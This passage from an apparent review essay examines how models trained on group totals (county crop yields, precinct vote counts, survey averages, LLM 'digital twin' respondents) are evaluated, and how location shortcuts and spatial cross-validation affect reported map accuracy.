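Real fields differ in size, and larger ones count for more in the pixel score, so these estimates could be far off. Even so, the two soybean models predict field averages almost equally well but differ greatly in how well they predict yield variation within fields. A farmer in Argentina could probably use the map to decide where in a field to put more fertiliser. In Uruguay, the map would be little better than assuming a uniform yield across the field.

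In the Uruguayan data, differences between field averages account for about 45 percent of the variance among pixels. A model that predicted only the correct field average for each pixel would therefore score about 0.45. If the Canadian fields are similar, the county-trained canola model could have reached most of its 0.51 with hardly any skill at predicting differences within a field.

### A pixel benchmark without pixel yields

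AgroBench, the dataset that labels every pixel with its county's yield, has no harvester maps of its fields. Singh and colleagues present it as a benchmark for pixel-level yield learning, with 788,654 pixels and five crops from 2017 to 2024, but all its published scores are for county averages. The best model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), has an R² of 0.58.

Even as a county score, this number is hard to interpret. The benchmark keeps each crop's yield in its original unit, which is pounds per acre for cotton and bushels per acre for the other four crops. A typical corn yield is about 180 and a typical soybean yield about 50, while cotton might average 700. Missing a cotton yield by 100 pounds adds 10,000 to the sum of squared errors, but a similar relative error for soybeans, 5 bushels, adds 25.

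A rough calculation suggests that the score mostly reflects differences between crops. The random forest's RMSE of 120 and R² of 0.58 imply a total variance of about 34,000. If we use the averages above, plus 50 for wheat and 60 for sorghum, and weight each crop by its number of county-years in the benchmark, the differences between crops alone produce a variance of about 32,000. A model given only the name of the crop could therefore reach an R² of around 0.9, or around 0.7 if cotton averages 600 pounds, and either would beat the best published baseline.

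The benchmark's records include coordinates and crop names, but Singh and colleagues list only satellite, climate and terrain variables as inputs to the baseline models. They don't explicitly say that they left out the other columns. The low scores suggest that the models did not have the crop names, and that much of the 0.58 measures how well the models recognised cotton.

Leaving out coordinates wouldn't prevent a location shortcut, because elevation and climate together can identify a county fairly well. The tests hold out years but not counties, so a model that relies on this shortcut could still score well.

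The paper states that its main limitation is that county labels don't capture differences within a county and are not pixel-level ground truth. It also notes that the benchmark covers only five US crops and that its baselines ignore the order of observations within a season. The researchers checked that the greenness of the pixels rises and falls as expected for each crop. This check supports the quality of the satellite data but doesn't show whether a predicted yield is right for its pixel.

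### Equal county errors, different explanations

Models with the same county error can attribute differences in yield between pixels to different inputs. *Aggregated Gaussian Processes with Multiresolution Earth Observation Covariates* (Zhu, Howes and colleagues, 2021) compares several models of soybean yields in the US crop belt, trained on 2015 yields and tested on 2017 yields. The inputs were location, greenness, rainfall and maximum temperature. Three of the models were Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict similar outcomes for similar inputs and estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

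One of the three models used only each county's average inputs. VBAgg converted location and greenness to the coarser grid of the weather data, then predicted a value for each pixel and averaged the predictions. MVBAgg, the new method, also made predictions for pixels but kept each input at its own resolution. The researchers estimated how much of the variance in each model's predictions came from each input or combination of inputs.

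| Model | County RMSE (log yield) | Largest contributions to the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| County averages | 0.103 | Greenness 55%; greenness with temperature 33%; location with greenness 2% |
| VBAgg | 0.114 | Location with greenness 25%; greenness 23%; location 20% |
| MVBAgg | 0.102 | Temperature 44%; location with temperature 19%; rainfall with temperature 6% |

Location, alone or combined with greenness, accounted for about 45 percent of VBAgg's variance, and VBAgg had the worst county error. Zhu and colleagues suspected that it had "overfitted on lon-lat" (longitude and latitude). The poor county score was a warning sign in this case, because the location patterns of 2015 didn't carry over well to 2017. Where regional differences are more stable, relying on location could improve the score.

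The other two models have nearly the same county errors, but one explains yields mainly by greenness and the other mainly by temperature, so their maps could look quite different within a county. The county yields don't show which model is better, and the study had no field yields that could. The study's map shows lower yields in Logan County, which the researchers plausibly attribute to high temperatures, but they didn't test this explanation.

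One test used artificial yields, made by applying known formulas to real satellite and weather data. Both pixel models recovered the general shape of the greenness formula from county averages alone, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of pixels. This shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The artificial yields were a sum of separate effects, as the new model assumes, and no hidden factor such as soil quality made some counties better than others.

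### Where coarse training recovered detail

Coarse training worked best for outcomes that leave visible traces in the images. Daytime images show roads and buildings, which correlate with lighting and income, so the models could learn the relationship from provinces and apply it within them. Life expectancy depends on things that are harder to see. A model can still match national averages for life expectancy, but the images provide little information for comparing provinces within a country.

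How researchers prepared the provincial data also affected accuracy. In the HDI study, models trained on each province's difference from its country's average predicted those differences better than models trained on the HDI itself. A model trained on the HDI itself reduces its error most by fitting the large gaps between countries, even if it uses features that are of little use within them. Weighting the images by population, which suits an index about people, gave a within-country R² of 0.52, compared with 0.24 when weighting by land area.

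With suitable data, models trained on coarse labels can lose surprisingly little accuracy. The model trained on provincial wealth explained 56 percent of the variation between survey clusters within countries, compared with 54 percent for an earlier model by other researchers trained on clusters. The comparison favours the provincial model somewhat, because anchoring gave it the correct provincial averages. In their 2023 working paper, Sherman and colleagues trained models on national averages alone, using as few as 86. Measured by how well their predictions correlated with outcomes, these models performed 44 to 87 percent as well as those trained on provinces. They were worse at predicting actual levels, especially within countries.

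Checking a map in one country, such as Indonesia, doesn't establish its accuracy in another, such as France. In the working paper, the R² for wealth within provinces was 0.24 in the most developed countries and 0.48 in the least developed. The researchers suggest that poorer countries may have larger differences to learn from, or that those differences are easier to see from above.

For crops, there is good evidence that a model trained on county or state averages can make predictions for municipalities, but only weak evidence that it can do so within fields. Better labels alone may not solve this. The models in Uruguay and Germany were trained on measured yields for hundreds of thousands of pixels and, by the rough estimates above, still explained little of the variation within a field. If satellite images contain too little information about those differences, a model trained on county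 averages can't recover them either, however well it predicts the county average.

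## Votes, turnout and survey answers: group totals checked against individuals

Researchers cannot directly check a model's predictions of how individuals vote, because the ballot is secret. Officials publish vote totals for each precinct and keep a voter file, which lists every registered voter with details such as age, party registration and the elections that person voted in, but not the candidates they chose.

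Campaigns want to know how individuals will vote so they can decide whom to contact. Polls cover only a sample of voters and can be wrong, as state polls were in 2016. *Using Poisson Binomial GLMs to Reveal Voter Preferences* (Rosenman and Viswanathan, 2018) therefore estimates each voter's choice from precinct totals.

### A probability for every voter

Their model gives voter i a probability of voting for one of two candidates,

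pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·xᵢ)),

where xᵢ contains the voter's features and θ the weights to learn. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the same weights in every precinct. The model then treats each vote as an independent draw, like the toss of a biased coin. A precinct total is the sum of these draws, and statisticians call its distribution *Poisson binomial*. If three voters have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance that the candidate gets exactly two votes is

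0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46,

with one term for each pair of voters who could have cast them.

Training looks for the weights that make the published totals most probable. Adding up every combination of voters is impossible for a real precinct, because the number of ways to choose 200 supporters from 500 voters has 145 digits. But the sum of many independent votes is approximately normal, with mean μ = Σpᵢ and variance φ² = Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the candidate got D votes, the log-probability of that total is therefore roughly

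−log φ − (D − μ)² / (2φ²),

plus a constant. The computer adjusts θ to raise the sum of this quantity over all precincts.

The first term favors confident predictions, because φ is small when every pᵢ is near 0 or 1, and the second favors a predicted total close to the true one. Swapping two voters' probabilities changes neither term, so only the shared weights connect a probability to a particular person. The method therefore depends on the assumptions of ecological inference, above all that a feature such as party registration has the same relationship to the outcome in every precinct after adjusting for the other features.

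### Pennsylvania in 2016

Rosenman and Viswanathan applied the model to the 2016 contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, using 7,141 Pennsylvania precincts with about 4.37 million votes. The features came from the voter file and from county statistics such as income, population density and racial composition. They also tried a small neural network in place of the logistic regression and tested both on precincts held out of training.

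| R² on held-out precincts | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Some precincts held out in every county | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Whole counties held out | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The network did better only when it had trained on other precincts in the same counties. Rosenman and Viswanathan concluded that it had fitted the training counties too closely, and they continued with the logistic regression.

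They had no individual votes to check against, so they made two test sets with approximate labels. The first contained voters in held-out precincts where at least 90 percent of people had chosen the same candidate. The model gave voters an average 18.9 percent chance of supporting Clinton in the precincts Trump won and 79.6 percent in the precincts she won. Both averages are on the correct side of 50 percent but at least 8.9 points too close to it. The test is also a weak check on individual predictions, since a model that gave every voter their precinct's overall share would get both averages exactly right.

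The second test assumed that people who had voted in a party's primary went on to support its nominee. The model gave Democratic primary voters an average 72 percent chance of supporting Clinton and Republican primary voters an average 11.6 percent chance. A study that Rosenman and Viswanathan cite found that about 12 percent of each party's primary voters supported the other party's nominee, so the Republican figure is about right and the Democratic figure is roughly 16 points too low.

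This is a better test of individual predictions, because Democrats and Republicans live in the same precincts. But party registration and primary voting are inputs to the model. In the final version, their weights alone make the predicted odds of supporting Clinton about 23 times higher for a registered Democrat who voted in the Democratic primary than for an otherwise identical registered Republican who voted in the Republican primary. The test therefore confirms that the model learned the obvious difference between the parties, but it can't show whether the model identifies the Democrats who defected, whom a campaign would most like to find.

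Living in an apartment had the largest positive weight in the final model, larger than the weight for being a registered Democrat. Rosenman and Viswanathan attribute this to Clinton's strength in cities, especially Philadelphia. If so, the model may overestimate Clinton's support among apartment dwellers in small towns, and no one could detect the mistake from precinct totals alone.

### Turnout, where individual outcomes are public

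Votes are secret, but officials record who voted. Rosenman (2019) used these records in *Some New Results for Poisson Binomial Models* to test the method on all 316,724 registered voters in Morris County, New Jersey. Rosenman trained the models on the number of ballots cast in each of 396 precincts, then checked their predictions against each person's turnout record. The test covered the four general elections from 2014 to 2017, in which turnout ranged from 19 to 76 percent.

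One set of models used only age, party, gender and whether the person lived in an apartment. Another set added nine variables on whether and how the person had voted in that year's primary and in the elections of the previous four years. Rosenman also trained a logistic regression on the individual outcomes to show how well the same features could predict outcomes with full information.

The simplest method that used only totals labeled everyone in a precinct with the precinct's turnout rate, then fitted a logistic regression to those labels. AgroBench does the same with county yields. Ecological regression, an older method, averages the predicted probabilities in each precinct and treats the total as if everyone there had that average probability. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the four elections. AUROC here is the chance that a method ranks a random person who voted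 above a random person who didn't.

| Average AUROC (%) | Demographics only | With voting history |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on individual outcomes | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Poisson-binomial model | 71.5 | 83.3 |
| Ecological regression | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Precinct rate as everyone's label | 66.7 | 75.4 |
| Neural network trained on totals | 49.8 | 75.9 |
| Alternating Mean Map | 59.5 | 48.9 |

The Poisson-binomial model usually came close to the model trained on individual outcomes, even though it had only one total for every 800 people. It beat the other methods that used only totals in seven of eight comparisons, and narrowly lost to ecological regression in the eighth. But in 2015, when only 19 percent of people voted, the version with voting history scored 81.0 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for the model trained on individual outcomes.

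The small number of weights probably explains much of this success. With random groups, each total gives roughly as much information as one individual label, and a few hundred labels are enough to fit a logistic regression with 4 or 13 features. The neural network, which has about 150 weights when it uses voting history, did much worse.

The neural network's result also shows the risk of tuning on group scores. Its accuracy depended heavily on its random starting weights and on how long it trained. Rosenman tried ten sets of starting weights and four training lengths, then chose the version with the smallest squared error on the turnout rates of 40 held-out precincts. When the network used only demographics, the chosen versions ranked individuals no better than chance on average.

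Rosenman tuned several other methods in the same way. One of them, Mean Map, had an AUROC of 31.9 percent for 2014 with demographics, so reversing its ranking would have given 68.1 percent. Rosenman suspects that a different proxy would have led to better settings. The paper doesn't give individual scores for the rejected versions, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from the choice of settings and how much from the methods themselves.

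The AUROC compares people across the whole county, so a model could raise its score partly by recognising high-turnout precincts. Scoring the raw precinct rates would have measured this directly, but Rosenman didn't do that. The rates alone probably couldn't get close to 83 percent. If overall turnout were 45 percent and precinct rates had a standard deviation of 8 points, ranking everyone by their precinct's rate would score only about 59 percent.

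A more important reservation is that turnout is easier to predict than vote choice. People who voted in the last four elections usually vote in the next one, so counting past votes would probably rank people well without any training. The voter file doesn't record whom they voted for. The experiment is strong evidence that precinct totals can train a useful model of individuals, but it doesn't show how accurate a campaign's scores for candidate support are.

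### Los Angeles in 2026

Cannon and Rosenman (2026), in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, used a recent version of the method to ask which residents of Los Angeles elect its City Council. They divided ballots from 2022 and 2024 into about 1,600 to 2,000 groups by precinct and voting method, then estimated each voter's chance of having supported the winner. The estimates averaged 70 percent for Black voters, 62 percent for White voters, 56 percent for Hispanic voters and 52 percent for Asian voters.

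California's voter file doesn't record race, so the study estimated that too, from names and the racial make-up of each person's census block. Some of what the model attributes to race could therefore be due to the neighbourhood.

Cannon and Rosenman report that the fitting procedure settled on stable weights. When they repeated the analysis for the 2022 mayoral race, they got similar figures for how often each group's voters had backed the winner in their own district, which suggests the pattern isn't peculiar to a few uncompetitive council races. However, both analyses use the same method and the same estimates of race, so they could share the same errors. The researchers could check turnout against official records, but they had no individual votes to check their estimates of candidate support. Their recommendations, such as replacing low-turnout primaries, depend mostly on who votes.

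### The best model for individuals and the best for states

The union-membership study *How Low Can You Go?* had individual answers from hundreds of thousands of survey respondents, so it could score the same models on both individuals and state rates. The table gives its results for 2019. State error is the root mean squared error in percentage points, and the last column is the standard deviation of predicted rates across congressional districts within a state.

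| Model | AUROC on individuals (%) | State error | Spread within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 66.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hierarchical model (chosen) | 80.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| XGBoost | 81.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 81.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Random forest given the state | 82.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 76.5 | 13.9 | 0.9 |

The state-only model had the smallest state error but ranked individuals worst. It gives everyone in a state the same probability, as model A did with regions in the disease example, so it can't distinguish between districts in the same state. Among the models the researchers considered choosing, XGBoost ranked individuals best but had nearly twice the state error of the hierarchical model.

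XGBoost was at a disadvantage partly because its inputs didn't include the state a person lived in. Adding the state to a random forest's inputs improved both scores, so accuracy on individuals and accuracy on states don't always conflict. The two differed more clearly for naive Bayes, which ranked individuals fairly well but missed state rates by about 14 points. AUROC can be good even when all the predictions are too high, because it depends only on their order.

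The researchers also tested the chosen model below the state level, in 81 large counties where the survey had enough respondents. The model's estimates of how far each county was from its state's average correlated at about 0.6 with the survey's. But counties typically differed from their state's average by only 1.4 points in the model, compared with 3.7 in the survey. Sampling noise inflates the survey figure, but the researchers say their method also pulls county estimates too close to the state average.

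Another source of union membership figures failed this test. Unions report their membership to the federal government, and other researchers had added up these reports by the location of each union's office. The state totals agreed well with the survey, but differences between counties in the same state were virtually uncorrelated with those in the survey. In Albany County, New York, the count of members was 210 percent of the workforce because a statewide teachers' union has its address there.

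### Simulated survey respondents

Language models raise a similar problem when researchers use them in place of survey respondents. The researcher gives the model a description of a person and asks it to answer as that person would. Unlike the vote models, these models don't learn from group totals, so they share only the evaluation problem. Everyone who answers a question forms a group, and a model can get the group's average answer right without correctly predicting how any two people in it differ.

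*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of *digital twins*, which are simulations of particular people based on their earlier answers. Each twin was based on one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on 1,784 people and their twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale.

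| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so it measures whether the twins of people with high answers also give high answers. The twins' accuracy was 75 percent, but the model reached 73 percent without any information about the person. The twins' average answers weren't especially good either. They differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

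Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed 133 of these questions and found that human and simulated averages had a correlation of 0.77 across questions. They then subtracted each question's average human answer from both the human and simulated answers. The squared correlation between the remainders, which measures how much of the variation among people the predictions can account for, was 4.4 percent. They repeated the analysis on three other datasets and compared each model with a baseline that predicted each person's answer as the average of other people's answers.

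| Dataset | Language model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Variation among people explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-twin studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey used to build the twins | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the baseline uses human answers that the language models didn't have. But the baseline doesn't distinguish between individuals at all, so its higher scores mean that this kind of accuracy is no evidence of skill at predicting individuals. The models do have a little of that skill. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the twins' predictions to other people in the same study, the 4.4 percent fell to at most 0.04 percent in 10,000 attempts.

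People also answer inconsistently, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. In the survey used to build the twins, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 percent of the variation among people was stable, so the language model, which explained 5.3 percent of the variation, captured only about 9 percent of what was possible. A simple regression that could learn from other participants' answers explained 15.4 percent using the same personal records, so the records contained information that the language model didn't use.

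In the digital-twin studies, training on human answers raised the spread of simulated answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting how a particular person would answer a particular question. Realistic variety in the group's answers is therefore poor evidence that the model predicts individuals accurately.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared simulated answers with each person's own answer and with an estimate of the average answer among people with the same characteristics. Answers from two language models correlated at 0.55 and 0.59 with the average, but only at 0.26 and 0.28 with the person's own answer. People's own answers correlated at 0.44 with the average. If the simulated answers contained no information about a person beyond that average, their correlations with the person's own answer would be about 0.24 and 0.26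 (0.55 and 0.59 multiplied by 0.44), only slightly below the actual figures.

Some models also exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four language models using only demographic descriptions. On a US social survey, all four closely reproduced the overall distribution of answers when asked for probabilities, but none predicted individuals better than a table of the most common answer for each demographic group. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but about 67 percent in one simulation. A company using such simulations to find its most receptive customers could choose the wrong group, even if the overall distribution were right.

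Models can predict individual votes well when the profiles they are given include a strong predictor, such as ideology. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026, *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*) gave two models profiles that included ideology and asked them to predict the votes of real respondents in three US presidential elections. The models correctly predicted the votes of 79 to 86 percent of respondents. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also came within about 3 points of the overall Democratic share in every election, but underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points.

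Accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of error because it ignores the direction of mistakes. Suppose a model predicts the wrong party for 150 of 1,000 men, so its accuracy is 85 percent. If 75 mistakes favour each party, the predicted vote share is exactly right. If 125 favour the Republicans and 25 the Democrats, the predicted Democratic share is 10 points too low.

Attempts to correct such errors can make them worse without affecting accuracy. Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community. For 2020, its accuracy stayed at about 85 percent, but its overestimate of the Democratic share among Native American respondents rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That group had only 89 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Removing gender from the profiles worked better. It cut Claude's largest error for men or women by 42 percent with almost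 no change in accuracy.

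## How much of the accuracy comes from location

A language model can match the average survey answer with little information about the person it simulates. Similarly, a mapping model can score well with little more than the location of each place. Researchers can measure how much location contributes by training a second model on location alone, or by testing the full model in places far from all its training data. Most of the models they have tested this way learned from measurements of villages, neighbourhoods or forest plots, not totals for large regions, so location shortcuts can arise even when the training labels are detailed.

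### How a model uses coordinates

Latitude and longitude are awkward inputs because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, so two neighbouring islands can have opposite values. A degree of longitude also covers about 111 kilometres at the equator but almost nothing near the poles. A *coordinate encoder* replaces the two coordinates with a longer list of numbers that changes smoothly over the globe.

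One common encoder uses *spherical harmonics*, a fixed set of wave patterns on a sphere. For latitude φ and longitude λ, the simplest patterns after a constant are proportional to

sin φ, cos φ cos λ and cos φ sin λ.

The first of these rises from the South Pole to the North Pole, and the other two rise and fall around the equator. Higher-degree patterns have more and narrower bands. The patterns up to degree L give (L + 1)² features. The model in *Urban functional knowledge transfer through global representations amid uneven data* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a degree-8 encoder, so it turns each location into 81 numbers.

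A linear model can only compute a weighted sum of these patterns. At degree 8 the narrowest bands are about 2,500 kilometres wide, so the sum can describe broad regions of a continent but not a county. Decision trees and neural networks can be far more precise, because they can infer the location from the combination of values. The three simple patterns above are enough to determine latitude and longitude exactly.

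Other encoders learn from satellite images. During training, the encoder receives an image's coordinates and learns to produce the same list of numbers that an image model calculates from the image. Afterwards it needs only coordinates, and *Location Encoders* (2026) compares it to a lookup table indexed by coordinates. In that paper, the outputs of one such encoder, SatCLIP, varied in the equivalent of only 8 independent directions when it was trained alongside an untrained image model, but 89 when it learned to match one that was already trained.

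The paper also proves that if an encoder's output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in location, its outputs form a set of at most two dimensions, like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room, however many numbers each output contains. The same bound means that adjacent fields get similar features unless the multiple is very large.

LoCA, the paper's own encoder, learned from radar and optical images. It won 68.8 percent of its comparisons with five other encoders on 17 tasks, including land cover and wildfire forecasting. These results show which encoder stores the most useful description of a place, but not how much coordinates alone can predict, because LoCA's features include information from its training images.

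### Coordinates compared with satellite images

Liu and colleagues compared how well coordinates alone and satellite data predict official statistics for 4,088 census tracts in Los Angeles, Chicago and New York, and for 1,612 neighbourhoods in and around London, Birmingham and Leeds. They used the same type of neural network with three different inputs to predict five outcomes in each country, such as poverty and education. The first input was longitude and latitude. The second was AlphaEarth, a list of 64 numbers that summarises satellite observations of a place. The third came from PURE, the paper's new method, which combines AlphaEarth and location with patterns learned from the positions of shops, schools and other points of interest.

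| Average R² | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Longitude and latitude | 0.004 | 0.272 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.446 | 0.462 |
| PURE | 0.472 | 0.548 |

Liu and colleagues held out squares one kilometre wide, which left many test neighbourhoods close to training ones. Satellite data still did much better than coordinates in both countries, though the margin depended on the outcome. In the United States, AlphaEarth explained 64 percent of the variation in renting but only 14 percent of the variation in unemployment.

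The American coordinate score probably understates how well location can predict the labels. The researchers rescaled each input by its spread in the training data, and they appear to have fitted one model to all three cities. Los Angeles and New York are about 44 degrees of longitude apart, so after rescaling, New York City would span only about 0.03 standard deviations. The network would have had great difficulty telling one part of the city from another. Greater London would span about one standard deviation of the English data, which may partly explain the higher score there.

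Although this baseline is weak, its network could still tell the three American cities apart, so its near-zero score suggests that differences between cities explain very little of the variation. AlphaEarth's 0.446 therefore probably comes almost entirely from differences between neighbourhoods in the same city. The English scores are harder to interpret because coordinates may capture some variation that AlphaEarth misses, so subtracting 0.272 from 0.462 doesn't give the contribution of the satellite data.

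PURE includes coordinates, but they contribute little to its advantage. In a separate test on 15 cities, with points of interest from each city's own country, PURE raised average R² by 0.043 over AlphaEarth. The gain was 0.041 without coordinates, and 0.038 with coordinates but without any points of interest in the test city. The researchers still trained the final predictor on outcomes from that city, so the experiment shows that the features carry over to a new city, but not that a finished model would.

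Coordinates improved accuracy more for child poverty in Africa. Ip, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the KidSat Model*, predicted the share of children in each survey cluster who are severely deprived of at least one necessity, such as clean water or schooling. They combined satellite images with either spherical harmonics or a neural network that had learned to predict poverty from coordinates. They made the final prediction with either ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, or LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

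| Average error in the predicted share (0 to 1) | Ridge regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.198 | not tested |
| Images and spherical harmonics | 0.189 | 0.176 |
| Images and learned coordinate features | 0.189 | 0.185 |

Adding spherical harmonics to the linear model reduced the error by about 5 percent, and switching to decision trees reduced it by another 7 percent. Ip and colleagues suggest that trees can combine images with geography. Sparse vegetation, for example, is normal in the Sahel but may indicate poverty in the Congo Basin. The trees might also have used the harmonics to locate each cluster and predict the poverty level of its surroundings. With the learned coordinate features, trees reduced the error by only 2 percent, so most of their advantage depended on the form of the coordinates.

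The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no location-only model and no image-only model with trees. Ip and colleagues also drew their test clusters from the whole dataset, so a test village could have training villages nearby.

### Telling town from country

A model can use a cruder shortcut by distinguishing towns from countryside without identifying the exact place. Towns are usually richer and look different from above, so a model can predict much of the variation in wealth just by recognising buildings and roads.

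Chi, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, estimated wealth for squares 2.4 kilometres wide in 135 countries. They trained a model to predict wealth, as measured by household surveys in 66,819 villages and urban neighbourhoods, from satellite images and data on roads, population and mobile phone networks. The model explained 56 to 70 percent of the variation in wealth, depending on how they chose the test data, with the lowest figure when the test villages came from a different part of the country. They say much of this performance comes from telling urban from rural places, although the model also detects differences within each.

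Their most demanding check used a survey by the charity GiveDirectly of 5,703 Kenyan households in 44 squares across three small areas. The model explained 21 percent of the variation in poverty among those squares, compared with 76 percent in Togo and 50 percent in Nigeria in similar checks across whole countries. Within each of the three Kenyan areas, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.78, so the model had some skill at comparing places close together. But these figures are imprecise because the areas contained only 8, 10 and 26 squares. The Kenyan poverty score also covers education and consumption, so some of the apparent error comes from comparing different measures.

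Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, measured the effect in ten countries. They trained a linear model on satellite features in each country, then scored it on the whole country and on urban and rural places separately. The score was *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the true order and 0 if the two are unrelated. They also simulated aid programmes that tried to select the poorest fifth of places.

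| Range across ten countries | Whole country | Urban places only | Rural places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth that the programme selects | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

In every country, the rank correlation among urban places, rural places or both was at least 0.09 lower than in the country as a whole. Choosing places at random would find 20 percent of the poorest fifth, so the maps are still useful within urban and rural areas. But a government planning a rural programme shouldn't expect the maps to be as accurate in rural areas as they are nationally.

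Part of the drop is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose wealth has a variance of 1, half of it between town and country and half within each. A model whose squared error averages 0.4 everywhere has an R² of 0.6 nationally but only

1 − 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.2

within either. A model that could tell only whether a place was urban would score 0.5 nationally and 0 within. A lower score among rural places therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on urbanisation. It is still the right score for judging a rural programme, whatever the cause.

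The simulated national programmes also divided aid unfairly between urban and rural areas. Predictions tend to be too close to the average, which makes poor rural places look richer than they are. In eight countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have with true wealth figures. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points more, probably because the model missed poor places in built-up areas.

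Aiken and colleagues tried correcting the average prediction for urban and rural places. This often helped in the countries where rural areas had received too little, but it could make the imbalance worse in the other two. It also required reliable records of which places were urban. When the researchers predicted this from the satellite data instead, the correction brought no significant improvement in most countries.

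The urban shortcut can also raise a within-group score. Most provinces contain both towns and villages, so a model could rank a province's municipalities fairly well by how built-up they are. Some of the within-province skill that Sherman and colleagues found in their human development estimates may come from this shortcut, which would be little help to an official choosing between two villages.

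### Testing a forest map far from its data

Two well-known maps of tropical forest biomass (the weight of living trees per hectare) had good reported accuracy but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) argue in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* that the usual way of testing such maps hides their weaknesses.

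One study used inventories of 11.8 million trees from logging concessions in five countries and averaged the biomass over squares one kilometre wide. It then trained a random forest to predict this biomass from 36 satellite, climate, terrain and soil variables, without coordinates. It tested the model with *cross-validation*, which divides the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. It did this once with random parts and once with 44 geographic clusters, each up to 150 kilometres across.

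| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random parts | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82.0 |

R² here is a squared correlation, so it ignores errors in the overall level. Comparing the squared errors in the last two rows gives a slightly lower value for the geographic test, 1 − 77.5² / 82² ≈ 0.11.

Ploton and colleagues also tested single squares after removing all training data within a chosen distance. R² was about 0.50 with nothing removed, 0.15 at 50 kilometres and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. A random forest trained on coordinates alone had very similar scores at every distance. The 36 variables therefore added little or nothing to what location could predict.

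Leaving out coordinates did not remove the shortcut, because climate and terrain can also reveal location. When the researchers used the model's climate and terrain variables to predict where each square was, the typical error was only about 25 kilometres. The same risk applies to AgroBench's county yields.

Ploton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a published world map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. The original model used 73 variables and had an R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation. A model that used only coordinates scored 0.80. The original score is therefore weak evidence that the extra variables explain where nematodes live, though they may still carry real information.

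Satellites may still be able to measure biomass despite the forest result. The satellite inputs were averaged over ten years, which hides seasonal changes. The sensor also becomes uninformative above roughly 100 tonnes per hectare, and these forests averaged 296. Ploton and colleagues expect newer laser and radar missions to do much better. They claim only that the earlier maps would be no better than interpolating between the measured places, not that the maps are necessarily wrong.

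### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the conclusion that map-makers should hold out whole areas. They argue that a map's accuracy is a fact about the places on it, and that measuring a suitable random sample of those places gives an unbiased estimate.

Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, sets out the conditions. Every place must have a known, non-zero chance of selection, and the choice of test places must not depend on how the researchers trained the model. Suppose a map has N places, eᵢ is the error at place i and πᵢ is the chance of selecting that place. The estimate of the map's mean squared error is

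(1/N) × the sum of eᵢ² / πᵢ over the selected places.

Place i is sampled with probability πᵢ and, when sampled, adds eᵢ² / πᵢ to the sum, so its expected contribution is eᵢ². The estimate is therefore right on average for any model, however similar neighbouring places are. Researchers don't need to correct for spatial autocorrelation or keep test places away from the training data.

Spatial cross-validation has no such guarantee. It removes training data near each test location, which can make prediction harder than it is for the actual map. Wadoux and colleagues found in a simulation of biomass mapping that random cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation. When the data were strongly clustered, with large differences in sampling density, they found that random cross-validation did poorly and spatial cross-validation did even worse. They conclude that spatial cross-validation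 has no theoretical basis and that nobody should use it to assess map accuracy.

A small example shows why either method can mislead. Suppose a model's squared error averages 40 at places close to its training data and 100 at places far away. If 80 percent of the map is close to the data, the true average is

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52.

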